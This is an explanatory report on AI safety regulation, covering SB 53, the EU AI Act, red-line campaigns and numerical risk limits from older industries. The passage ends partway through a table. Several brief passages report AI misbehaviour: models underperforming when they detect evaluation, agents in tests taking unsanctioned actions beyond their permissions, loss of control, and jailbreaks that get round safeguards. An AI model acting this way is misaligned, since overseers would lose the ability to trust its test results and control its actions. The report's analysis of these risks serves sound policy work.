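# Minimum safety and security standards for AI: what they should protect, who sets them and how they are enforced

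## What a minimum standard for AI is

A minimum standard for artificial intelligence (AI), or baseline, is a requirement that every developer in its scope must meet. These developers are mostly companies that build general-purpose models, the programs behind services such as ChatGPT and Claude. Such models can write text and software, analyse data and carry out long tasks on a computer. Most of the steps these companies take to address the dangers of their models are voluntary. Twelve companies published or updated a plan for managing serious risks during 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. Only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into legal duties.

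Safety means freedom from harm that an AI system causes, such as when a model gives dangerous medical advice or wipes a company's records. Security means protecting the system itself against people who would steal it, tamper with it or misuse it. The distinction is not sharp, and Bengio and colleagues classify malicious misuse under safety.

Model weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that a model learns in training. A thief would want them because anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines and alter it, including by training it to stop refusing requests. Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, and such a model is called an open-weight model.

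A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose capabilities are at or near the highest that exist at the time. That definition is hard to write into a statute, so lawmakers use a proxy. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which California enacted in September 2025, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. According to AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), the count includes computing used for later modifications. As Bengio and colleagues point out, developers now also improve models by letting them compute for longer while answering. A threshold based on training doesn't count that computing, so it is already a less accurate proxy than it was.

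### Laws, promises, technical standards and best practice

Several kinds of document can set a minimum standard, and a document's name can be a misleading guide to whether it does. The standard is usually set in law, because a government can bind developers that would not comply voluntarily. But an AI law does not necessarily set a minimum level of safety. SB 53, for example, mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and follow them.

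A voluntary commitment binds only the company that makes it, and that company can change or drop it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by July.

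A technical standard is a document that a recognised body approves by consensus, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Best practice is whatever the most careful developers do, such as testing a model in a way that does not underestimate its abilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that studies and tests frontier models, includes this practice.

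At the World Trade Organization, a "standard" is voluntary and a compulsory requirement is called a "technical regulation", as Australia's foreign ministry explains in DFAT's *Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) in the WTO*. A minimum standard for AI would be a technical regulation in that vocabulary. In civil aviation, by contrast, *International Standards and Recommended Practices*, from the United Nations' civil aviation agency (ICAO), defines a Standard as a specification whose uniform application is "necessary" for safety or regularity, and to which states "will conform". A Recommended Practice is only "desirable", and states "will endeavour to conform" to it. Instead of conforming to a Standard, a state may notify ICAO that its own practice differs.

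European AI rules combine a minimum standard with best practice. The EU's AI Act places safety duties on companies that used at least 10^25 operations to train a model they offer in the EU, and a Code of Practice explains how they can comply, according to METR. Signatories of the Code promise a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, which METR (2025) reads as a duty to meet and exceed best practice. A minimum of that kind rises whenever the best developer improves, but companies cannot tell from the text how much is enough. Legislation also now draws on companies' safety frameworks, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores twelve of them against 65 criteria from established risk management.

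### Six links in a chain

An effective standard has six parts: a specified harm, the level of risk of that harm that society will tolerate, a requirement that should keep the risk below that level, a test of whether a developer has met the requirement, evidence of compliance for someone outside the developer, and a consequence for a breach. SB 53 is strong on some of these parts and weak on others.

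| Link | What it settles | What SB 53 provides |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | What the rule guards against | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of specified kinds |
| Tolerable risk | How much danger may remain | Each large developer defines its own thresholds |
| Requirement | What the developer must do | Write, publish and follow a safety framework |
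| Test | How to tell whether that is enough | The developer chooses and describes its method |
| Evidence | What outsiders can check | Public reports, and incident reports to the state |
| Consequence | What follows a breach | A civil penalty of up to $1 million |

SB 53 is deliberately lenient. An analysis for legislators, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), calls the bill "very light-touch" and notes that it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. A developer could therefore comply in full by publishing generous thresholds and keeping to them. Earlier drafts included independent audits from 2030 and a maximum penalty of $10 million, but legislators dropped the audits and reduced the penalty to meet opponents' concerns.

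A rule that doesn't name the harm it is meant to prevent tends to accumulate paperwork, because nobody can show that a given form is irrelevant. If the rule doesn't set a tolerable level of risk, each developer picks its own. Companies have published capability thresholds, which are levels of tested ability at which stronger safeguards begin, but these differ substantially. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) argue that these differences make it hard for outsiders to compare the companies' requirements or verify that a model has crossed a threshold. If no requirement is tied to a test's result, a developer could report that its model helps novices write malicious software and still release it.

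The test has been hard to apply in practice. When Anthropic (2026) explained its February revision, it reported that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing them does not show that the risk is high, either. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models arrive before they finish. A rule of the form "if the model can do this, add that safeguard" is hard to follow when nobody can tell whether the model can do it. Anthropic added the safeguards as a precaution, but a company in more of a hurry could decide not to.

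Older industries have had time to develop safety standards. Carmakers have ISO 26262, and British regulations of 1992 require offshore oil and gas operators to produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that an installation is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) compares frontier AI with these industries and finds that it lacks such standards.

When evidence or consequence is missing, the failure is less visible. Outsiders have made few assessments of whether developers follow their own frameworks, partly because no standardised external audit exists. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of earlier voluntary promises that found companies kept them unevenly. The US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation charges in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that all three top developers have weakened or sidestepped their safety promises within two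 years, and that "no external standard stood in the way". The group is campaigning for federal regulation, so the charge is partisan. Still, Anthropic's rewriting of its policy is a documented case of a developer changing terms that it alone had set.

### Why a floor may be needed

Developers spend money and time on safeguards, while much of the harm those safeguards prevent would fall on other people. Bengio and colleagues give the example of sexual images that someone makes with an AI system without the subject's consent. The harm to the victim does not appear in the developer's accounts. Courts can sometimes make the developer pay for such harm, but it is hard to trace a harm to one design choice, and responsibility is spread across the developer, the firm that built the application and the user.

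*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that the major developers would be unable to pay for the damage they cause. It points instead to the incentives around safety research, which is expensive at the outset and also benefits rivals, so each company has a reason to do too little of it. Competition adds to the problem, because a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. Companies are aware of this pressure, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's own charter on the fear of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

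In an invented example of the mechanism, two developers, A and B, each decide whether to pay for safeguards. The figures are profits in arbitrary units.

| Invented example | B complies | B skips safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | A 50, B 50 | A 20, B 70 |
| A skips safeguards | A 70, B 20 | A 40, B 40 |

If B complies, A earns 50 by complying and 70 by skipping. If B skips, A earns 20 by complying and 40 by skipping. A therefore earns 20 more by skipping whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both skip and earn 40, though each would have earned 50 if both had complied. Neither can fix this alone, because a developer that starts complying while its rival skips falls from 40 to 20.

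The expected penalty for skipping is the fine multiplied by the chance that a breach leads to it. If it exceeds 20, complying becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. With an expected penalty of 25, skipping earns 45 and complying earns 50 if the rival complies. If the rival skips, skipping earns 15 and complying earns 20. Weaker checks require a larger fine. A fine of 100 is enough if one breach in four leads to a fine, but if only one in ten does, the fine has to exceed 200.

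The table leaves out effects on the public. With these numbers, the developers gain from an enforced minimum standard, which may be part of why some of them ask for one. If the two 40s were 60s, both developers would prefer that neither had safeguards. The argument for a minimum standard would then rest entirely on harm to everyone else, and the expected penalty would have to exceed 40.

Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic announcing its own in 2023. This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the table, in which no developer moves first, but it is weaker evidence about expensive safeguards. Anthropic put its present safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, but it now thinks the stronger ones it had sketched for more capable models might be impossible without collective action. Its policy therefore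 separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry.

### The case against a floor, and what would answer it

A minimum standard can do harm, especially when regulators set it before they understand the danger. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so an early law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real sources of danger. Once a poor test is law, companies build for it and have less reason to look for a better one. Correcting the law is also slow. Major legislation takes years, while the best models improve from month to month. Even ICAO, with decades of practice, needs about two years to adopt or amend a standard.

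A uniform rule is hardest on new entrants, because tests, security staff and compliance lawyers do not cost proportionately less for a small company. Large developers also employ many of the experts whom rule-makers consult, and may steer a rule towards methods they already use.

The worry about false assurance is more fundamental, because it would apply even to a well-timed rule with fair costs. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and in experiments some have performed below their abilities when evaluated. Bengio and colleagues add that a team which attacks a system and finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low. A certificate hides these limits from customers and ministers, who may become less vigilant as a result, and a developer that would have done more may do only the minimum.

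A minimum standard can state the result a developer must achieve and leave the method open. Trade law already favours this approach, as article 2.8 of the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (LawNet's copy) requires states to base technical regulations on performance rather than design wherever appropriate. A minimum standard also needs a date for revision. A commentary on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act suggests reviewing the Code's safety chapter about every two years, which is a long time in this field.

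Performance rules, however, need a way to measure performance, which Anthropic found lacking in biology. Without one, a regulator can prescribe a procedure and risk locking it in, or demand a proof that nobody can supply. *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, calls for developers of the most capable systems to prove mathematically that people can control them, which would work as a ban until someone finds out how.

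Lawmakers can scale the duties to a company's size. SB 53 keeps its heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires a shorter report from other frontier developers. The legislature conceded in the act's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that the state may then need another law.

The risk of false assurance is harder to address. A certificate would at least have to state which dangers the testers looked for and what access they had, and the developer's duties would have to continue after release. Amodei now proposes something close to this, with independent testers examining the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control (people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system) and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government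 could block a release or reverse it.

Until 2026 he favoured disclosure laws for developers. He changed his mind because of new evidence, chiefly the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, one of his own company's models. The timing objection therefore has to be answered separately for each danger. It is now much weaker for cyberattacks, because models have demonstrated what they can do, but it remains stronger for biological weapons, where test results are still ambiguous.

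## What the standards should protect

California's SB 53 guards against deaths, serious injuries and property damage on a large scale. Other proposals cover more, and five interests recur in them: life and health, which biological or chemical weapons threaten; essential services such as hospitals, power and water; human control over AI systems; human control over decisions about killing and nuclear weapons; and the wellbeing of users in crisis, including children. The evidence of danger is much better for some of these interests than for others, and a duty on developers would protect some far more effectively than others.

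### Five interests and the routes to harm

An AI model could give an untrained person practical help with a biological weapon that previously only a specialist could give. Two studies from early 2026 tested whether models help novices with biology tasks, with different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as those with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Of the 77 people with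 models, 4 completed the central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without.

The models did help a little. People who had them got further through the intermediate steps, and 69% managed to grow cells, against 55% of the others, though chance could explain that difference. Part of the gap between the two studies probably comes from manual skill, which is hard to teach by chat. The models also made mistakes, often giving wrong DNA sequences. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, and the trial used models from mid-2025, so it is poor evidence that today's models are harmless. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out, through testing, that their models would give novices meaningful help.

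An AI model can help attack a hospital or water plant by finding a flaw in its software, writing code to exploit the flaw, or carrying out the whole attack as an agent, a system that performs long tasks with little supervision. Companies' security analyses already show state-associated groups using AI tools in their operations. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), US state lawmakers point to agents that hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. They infer that essential systems are also at risk, which is a small extrapolation because hospitals and utilities use much of the same software as other organisations.

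Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, told a United Nations meeting in September 2026 that loss of control requires three conditions: a system has a goal that people did not intend, it has enough ability to pursue that goal, and its surroundings let it act (ChinaTechNews, *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum*, 2026). A standard could address any of the three. Bengio doubts that restricting the surroundings will be enough on its own, because a capable system could get around the technical defences by persuading a person to help it.

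There is now direct evidence of AI agents exceeding their permissions. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and two developers each described agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. These events show that agents can have the ability and opportunity to take such action. They are weaker evidence of a lasting unintended goal, since an agent may break the rules only to finish the task its testers set.

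Standards for developers have the least reach over the use of armed force. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026 that algorithms reportedly play a growing part in choosing targets, and that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A developer can refuse to supply such systems. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War, according to the campaign website *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. But one company's refusal protects nobody if a competitor accepts the work. A minimum standard for all developers would normally solve that problem, but here the government that would have to enforce it is also the customer.

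When people in crisis confide in a chatbot, it may encourage a delusion or a plan to harm themselves, and developers now face lawsuits over this. Tests that grade single answers can miss this harm because it may build up over months of conversation. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* therefore suggests compulsory assessments before the release of systems meant for children, and monitoring afterwards. Sexual imagery of children is easier to address because, as Schwab and colleagues point out, a developer's choice of training data and safety training determines whether a model can produce it, wherever the user is.

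### A narrow floor or a broad one

One position is that minimum standards should protect only against mass death and loss of control. SB 53 comes close to this, as does Amodei's list of four dangers for independent testers to examine. The main argument for it is that rival governments share an interest in avoiding disasters that cross borders. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted treaties on nuclear and biological weapons during the Cold War. In 2024 the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, and fear of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for their countries' next summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

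Recent diplomacy gives this argument only partial support. Autonomous weapons are about as grave a subject as any on the list, yet a UN conference in Geneva ended in November 2026 with an agreement to keep talking until 2028. Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that most countries supported work towards a treaty, and that activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. President Trump had told the UN in September that his country "totally rejects" any global scheme for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He objects to international control itself, so a shorter list of dangers would not satisfy him. The nuclear agreement was probably easy because neither side wanted a machine to make that decision anyway.

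The opposing position is that the standards should also protect human rights and guard against surveillance, manipulation and the concentration of power. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026), for instance, calls for a ban on AI systems and uses that pose unacceptable risks to human rights. Supporters of this position can point to harms that are already happening. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a study for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, finds that crime, false information and failures of critical systems have already done considerable damage, while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood.

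That is a good reason to act on present harms, but it doesn't settle whether they belong in the same standard. Qiao and colleagues themselves put quick containment first for frequent, fast-spreading harms, and reserve advance tests and capability thresholds for consequences that are widespread and hard to reverse. Unlike fraud, where a court can order the fraudster to repay the victim, a pandemic can't be undone.

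A ban on mass surveillance is hard to enforce because the government responsible for enforcing it is often the one carrying out the surveillance. In 2021, all 193 UNESCO member states adopted a recommendation that calls for a ban on mass surveillance and social scoring, the rating of citizens by their behaviour. The recommendation is not binding, which may be why it was easy to adopt. Concentration of power is even harder to address in a standard for developers, because it is a feature of markets and governments that no test of a single model could detect. Manipulation is easier to address because researchers can measure persuasion. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which AI-written content was as persuasive as content written by people.

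Minimum standards are more usefully defined by whether a developer can prevent a harm through how it builds and releases a model than by how many deaths the harm could cause. They would then cover sexual imagery of children, although it is not a mass-casualty danger, and leave concentration of power to other law, such as competition law. But that other law may not exist. Schwab and colleagues examined rules relevant to general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China, and found that only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. In many countries, people would for now have little protection from harms that the minimum standards left out.

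### Red lines

A red line is an outright ban on a use or behaviour of AI. The idea comes partly from the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains that these treaties treat some risks as intolerable instead of trying to manage them.

Standards can ban certain uses of AI, which restricts what people do, or certain behaviours, which restricts how systems are designed. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, illustrates the difference with surveillance. If the use is banned, a city may not run AI surveillance in public spaces, even if its software could do so. If the behaviour is banned, the software itself must refuse to track the neighbours, even when its owner asks for help with home security. Banning a behaviour can prevent harm, but it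 also takes the function away from people with a legitimate reason to use it. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, prohibitions address what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Enforcing a ban on use has to wait until someone misuses the system.

Testers can check compliance with a ban only if they know what it covers. The OECD essay proposes identifying clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable cases, then working through examples until the grey area between them is negligible. A ban on "power-seeking" has a very large grey area, because an agent that reserves extra computing for a harmless task is also gaining resources. Self-replication is easier to define, since a tester can observe whether a system has copied itself without approval.

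Some existing proposals would fail this test. One example rule in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* would forbid the uncontrolled release of agents that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. Nobody could establish whether an agent does this by examining it alone, because the answer also depends on how quickly the defenders work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) avoids the problem by translating broad goals into rules about models, data and code, which an inspector can examine.

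Once the line is clear, the OECD essay would require developers to prove that their systems will not cross it. Developers would also have to guard against "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The essay concedes that developers probably could not supply this proof for many current language models, because the models' inner workings are too opaque and learning to imitate people does not make a model safe. It says developers who cannot supply the proof should change how they build AI. Taken literally, this requirement would keep many current models off the market, so lawmakers who want a rule to apply now have to specify a lower level of assurance than proof.

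### The Global Call and its deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* began at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, run it. It had more than 200 prominent signatories at its launch and now has more than 300, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation.

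The Call asked governments to agree on red lines, with enforcement in place, by the end of 2026. It left the choice of lines to scientists and diplomats. Its organisers also described a smaller step for the same date, either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by willing governments launching them.

In the first six months the organisers held six workshops in five countries. They report that the same six subjects came up every time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This is wider agreement than one would expect if the narrow position were right, although mass surveillance, one of the campaign's own examples, is missing. The organisers name Britain, Brazil, India and Japan among the governments that took part, but not the United States or China, so the workshops provide little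 evidence of what those two would accept.

Governments have since taken some action, but less than the Call asked for. In September 2026 more than 27 heads of state and government signed a statement that AI should remain under human control. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). By 6 December 2026 governments had not agreed on any set of red lines, and they will almost certainly miss the Call's deadline.

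### Limits on AI that improves itself

The campaign's organisers and a partner organisation made a more specific demand on 24 September 2026. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) until developers can do it safely, on the grounds that institutions already struggle to keep up. In RSI, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round of research faster. Companies now set, measure and judge their own limits, and the signatories want a common threshold that independent bodies verify.

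They make three further demands. An authority with enforcement powers should require developers to show that their most capable systems are safe, including systems that they use only internally. Auditors should choose what to test and be free to publish the results. Companies should report serious incidents quickly, and governments should prepare an international response that includes ways to shut systems down. Internal use matters especially because a model can speed up research inside a company for months before any release, and a standard that applied only at release would miss this.

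By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed the statement, far fewer than had signed the Call. One signatory, the Future of Life Institute, also published its own appeal for immediate limits, *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026).

The statement does not define the threshold, and defining it will be hard. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software, and that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). People still direct that work, so it may not count as self-improvement. The Call's example forbids systems that significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization", but a company could satisfy that wording by having an employee approve every change without reading it. A limit on how fast capabilities rise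 between independent tests would be harder to evade, though it would depend on the quality of the tests.

### From a slogan to a testable clause

Nearly everyone supports the slogan "AI must not help anyone make biological weapons", but nobody can test whether a model complies with it, because even a model that explains a biology textbook helps a little, as does the textbook itself.

The first task is to define what counts as help with making a biological weapon. Biologists and health officials could draw up a restricted list of tasks involved in making one. The list would clearly include instructions for making a dangerous virus spread more easily, but not an explanation of how a virus enters a cell. Advice on a failing cell culture is harder to classify because vaccine laboratories need it too. Part of the list would have to stay secret because it would also be useful to an attacker. In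 March 2026, the organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons began listing possible misuses of AI in that field.

The clause also needs a comparison and a pass mark. The trial by Hong and colleagues is a good example of the comparison. It used a control group with only the internet, a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one, and assessors who did not know which group a participant belonged to. Whether the models in the trial pass depends on the pass mark. They pass if the rule forbids a model that makes novices statistically significantly more successful, but fail if the developer must show that its model does not double a novice's chance of success. The trial's estimate for a typical task was a 1.4-fold increase, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so it could not exclude a doubling.

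The first wording is easier to pass with a small trial, because small trials seldom find significant differences. A large trial makes it easier to pass under the second, but large trials are expensive. Suppose that 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, as in this trial, and that the model makes no difference. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 460 people in each group, six times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling. Measuring an easier task would require fewer people, but the pass mark would have to change. For example, 55% of novices grew cells without AI, and doubling that rate would take it above 100%.

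An illustrative clause, with invented figures, could read:

> A developer may not release a covered model until an independent tester has confirmed either that (a) a novice using the model with its safeguards off is less than twice as likely to complete any task on the restricted list as a novice who has only the internet, or that (b) specialists who spend 500 hours trying cannot get working instructions for any task on the list from the model with its safeguards on. To confirm (a), the tester must use harmless substitutes for the tasks, and the upper end of the 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates must be below 2. A developer that publishes the model's weights may rely only on (a).

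The last sentence is there because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. When the evidence is ambiguous, as it was for Anthropic, the clause also requires the developer to keep its safeguards on and show that they work. Most companies would choose (b), which takes weeks less than a laboratory trial. But (b) shows only that those specialists failed in the time they had. Someone more skilled or patient may succeed after release, so the developer would also have to watch for new jailbreaks and repeat the test when one appears.

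## How much risk is too much

No test can completely rule out a disaster, so every minimum standard accepts some risk, whether or not it specifies how much. Regulators of chemical plants, aircraft and nuclear reactors specify the amount using risk thresholds, which are combinations of likelihood and severity that an activity must not exceed.

### Limits in three older industries

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three bands. An operator must reduce an unacceptable risk almost regardless of cost. People put up with a tolerable risk for some benefit, but the operator must keep reducing it until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. A broadly acceptable risk needs little beyond established good practice. For a member of the public, the tolerable band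 runs from a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year down to 1 in a million.

Those figures describe one person's chance of dying. HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It considers an accident that kills 50 or more intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This limit comes from a decision about the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger there, and ministers judged that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. The limit is therefore based on a political judgement, which engineers could inform but not calculate. HSE describes its criteria as guidelines and warns that this one may not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam.

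In aviation, the limit applies to each way an aircraft's systems can fail. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, calls a failure catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each such failure should have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour, and no single fault may cause it. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, faults in aircraft systems had been causing about four serious accidents in every 10 million flight hours, and regulators wanted fewer than one. They assumed that a large aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures and allowed each a hundredth of the total risk, which gives the limit of one in a billion.

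American nuclear regulators compare the risk from a reactor with the risks that people already face. Under the safety goals that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set in 1986, a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying of cancer, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of sudden death in an accident. If 50 in every 100,000 people die in accidents each year, a reactor should add no more than 1 in 2 million to the average neighbour's yearly risk of such a death. The goals are not binding, but the NRC reports that they influenced its regulatory decisions.

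The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's policy is that the yearly risk of a large release of radioactive material from a nuclear plant should be below one in a million. The Future of Life Institute misquotes this limit when it argues for numerical limits on AI. It writes that US plants must show a yearly meltdown risk below one in a million, but a reactor can melt down without a large release.

The unit in a risk limit matters as much as the number. If one conversation in a billion led to disaster, a chatbot service that handles a billion conversations a day would have a disaster every day on average. The nuclear goal's annual risk of 1 in 2 million is tiny for the few thousand people who live near a reactor, but a technology that imposed it on 340 million Americans would kill about 170 of them each year. AI models reach whole populations, so the closest precedent is HSE's limit on accidents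 with many deaths.

### Stretching the limit to larger disasters

HSE's figure covers accidents that kill 50 or more people, and the worst outcomes feared from AI would kill far more. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which its inspectors used for chemical sites until HSE withdrew it, offers one way to extend the limit, by assuming that frequency multiplied by deaths stays constant. Fifty deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year gives 0.01, so the yearly limit for any other number of deaths is 0.01 divided by that number.

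| Deaths in one event | Yearly limit | Share of each developer, if ten divide the limit | Combined frequency, if each of ten uses the full limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |

Every row below the first is an extrapolation. HSE made the assumption for chemical sites, and its experience with those sites doesn't support any limit for events that kill a million people.

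The result also depends heavily on the shape of the line. Keeping frequency times deaths constant treats one accident with 1,000 deaths as being as bad as 1,000 accidents with one death each. Someone who thinks the single large accident is worse could instead keep frequency times the square of deaths constant. The limit would then be 1 in 2 million a year for 1,000 deaths and 1 in 2 trillion a year for a million deaths, the latter 20,000 times stricter than in the table. HSE's guidance notes that research had questioned giving large accidents this extra weight. That doubt seems right for chemical plants. It is less convincing for a disaster so large that the survivors could not rebuild, because a country can recover from many small accidents and learn from each.

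The last two columns show why a limit for each company is not enough. If ten developers each run a 1 in 5,000 yearly risk of killing 50 people, the chance that at least one does so is about 1 in 500 a year, or 2% over a decade. (This is slightly too high if the developers' risks are linked, for instance because one trick gets round the safeguards of several models.) HSE applies its limit to each site separately, which makes some sense because each chemical plant endangers its own neighbourhood. But AI developers all endanger the same people, so there is a good case for setting a total limit and dividing it among them, as aviation divides its limit among 100 failures.

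Someone would then have to divide the overall limit among the companies. About five to eight companies fall under California's SB 53, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, so ten companies is a realistic number. If the shares were equal, each new entrant would tighten the limit for existing companies, giving them one more reason to keep new entrants out.

### What the laws call a catastrophe

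SB 53 also uses the number 50, but to define which harms count as catastrophic. The risk of such a harm must be "foreseeable and material". An earlier draft, which a California State Assembly committee analysed, set the number at more than 100 people.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same definition, word for word. Enforcement starts in January 2027, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" and defines it much more broadly.

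| | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured in one incident | No number; harm to public health or safety |
| Property damage | More than $1 billion in one incident | No number; significant impact on the EU market |
| Other harms | None | Harm to public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole |
| How likely | "Foreseeable and material" | Actual or reasonably foreseeable |
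| How it must come about | Expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading control | Through a highly capable general-purpose model, in a way that can spread at scale |

The American definition is easier to apply after a disaster, since investigators can count the dead. But it treats 51 serious injuries and a pandemic the same, and it leaves out harm that builds up gradually. If a chatbot contributed to 200 suicides over two years, no single incident would pass the threshold of 50. The definition also excludes harm from information a model provides if people could find substantially the same information elsewhere. That is reasonable for a single fact, but a model can do more damage by assembling scattered facts into a plan, and lawyers could argue for years over whether the plan was already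 public in "substantially similar form".

The European definition would probably cover the suicides as large-scale harm to public health. But it sets no threshold at which a risk becomes systemic, so a company and a regulator can both read the text correctly and still disagree about the same model.

None of these laws limits how often a harm may occur. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance that its model will contribute to 60 deaths, and decides this risk is not "material". That chance is five times HSE's limit for a chemical plant, but SB 53 contains no number the state could use to contradict the developer. Under the EU's Code of Practice, each company likewise sets and justifies its own criteria for an acceptable risk.

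### Why nobody can calculate the probability yet

Lawmakers may have left the number out because nobody could show that a model meets it. The simplest evidence would be a record of safe operation. A standard statistical rule puts the highest plausible accident rate (with 95% confidence) at three divided by the number of years of operation without an accident. Showing a rate below 1 in 5,000 a year therefore takes 15,000 accident-free years of operation. With 50 models in service at a time, that would take 300 calendar years, and the models would have to stay the same throughout.

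Aviation engineers estimate the risk of an accident by breaking it into parts. They estimate how often each component fails, using tests and service records from other aircraft, and combine the estimates. In theory, analysts could do the same for an AI disaster. The ranges below are invented, though it would be hard to prove any of them unreasonable.

| Step towards an attack that kills 1,000 people | Low guess | High guess |
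|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year that use the model | 0.1 | 10 |
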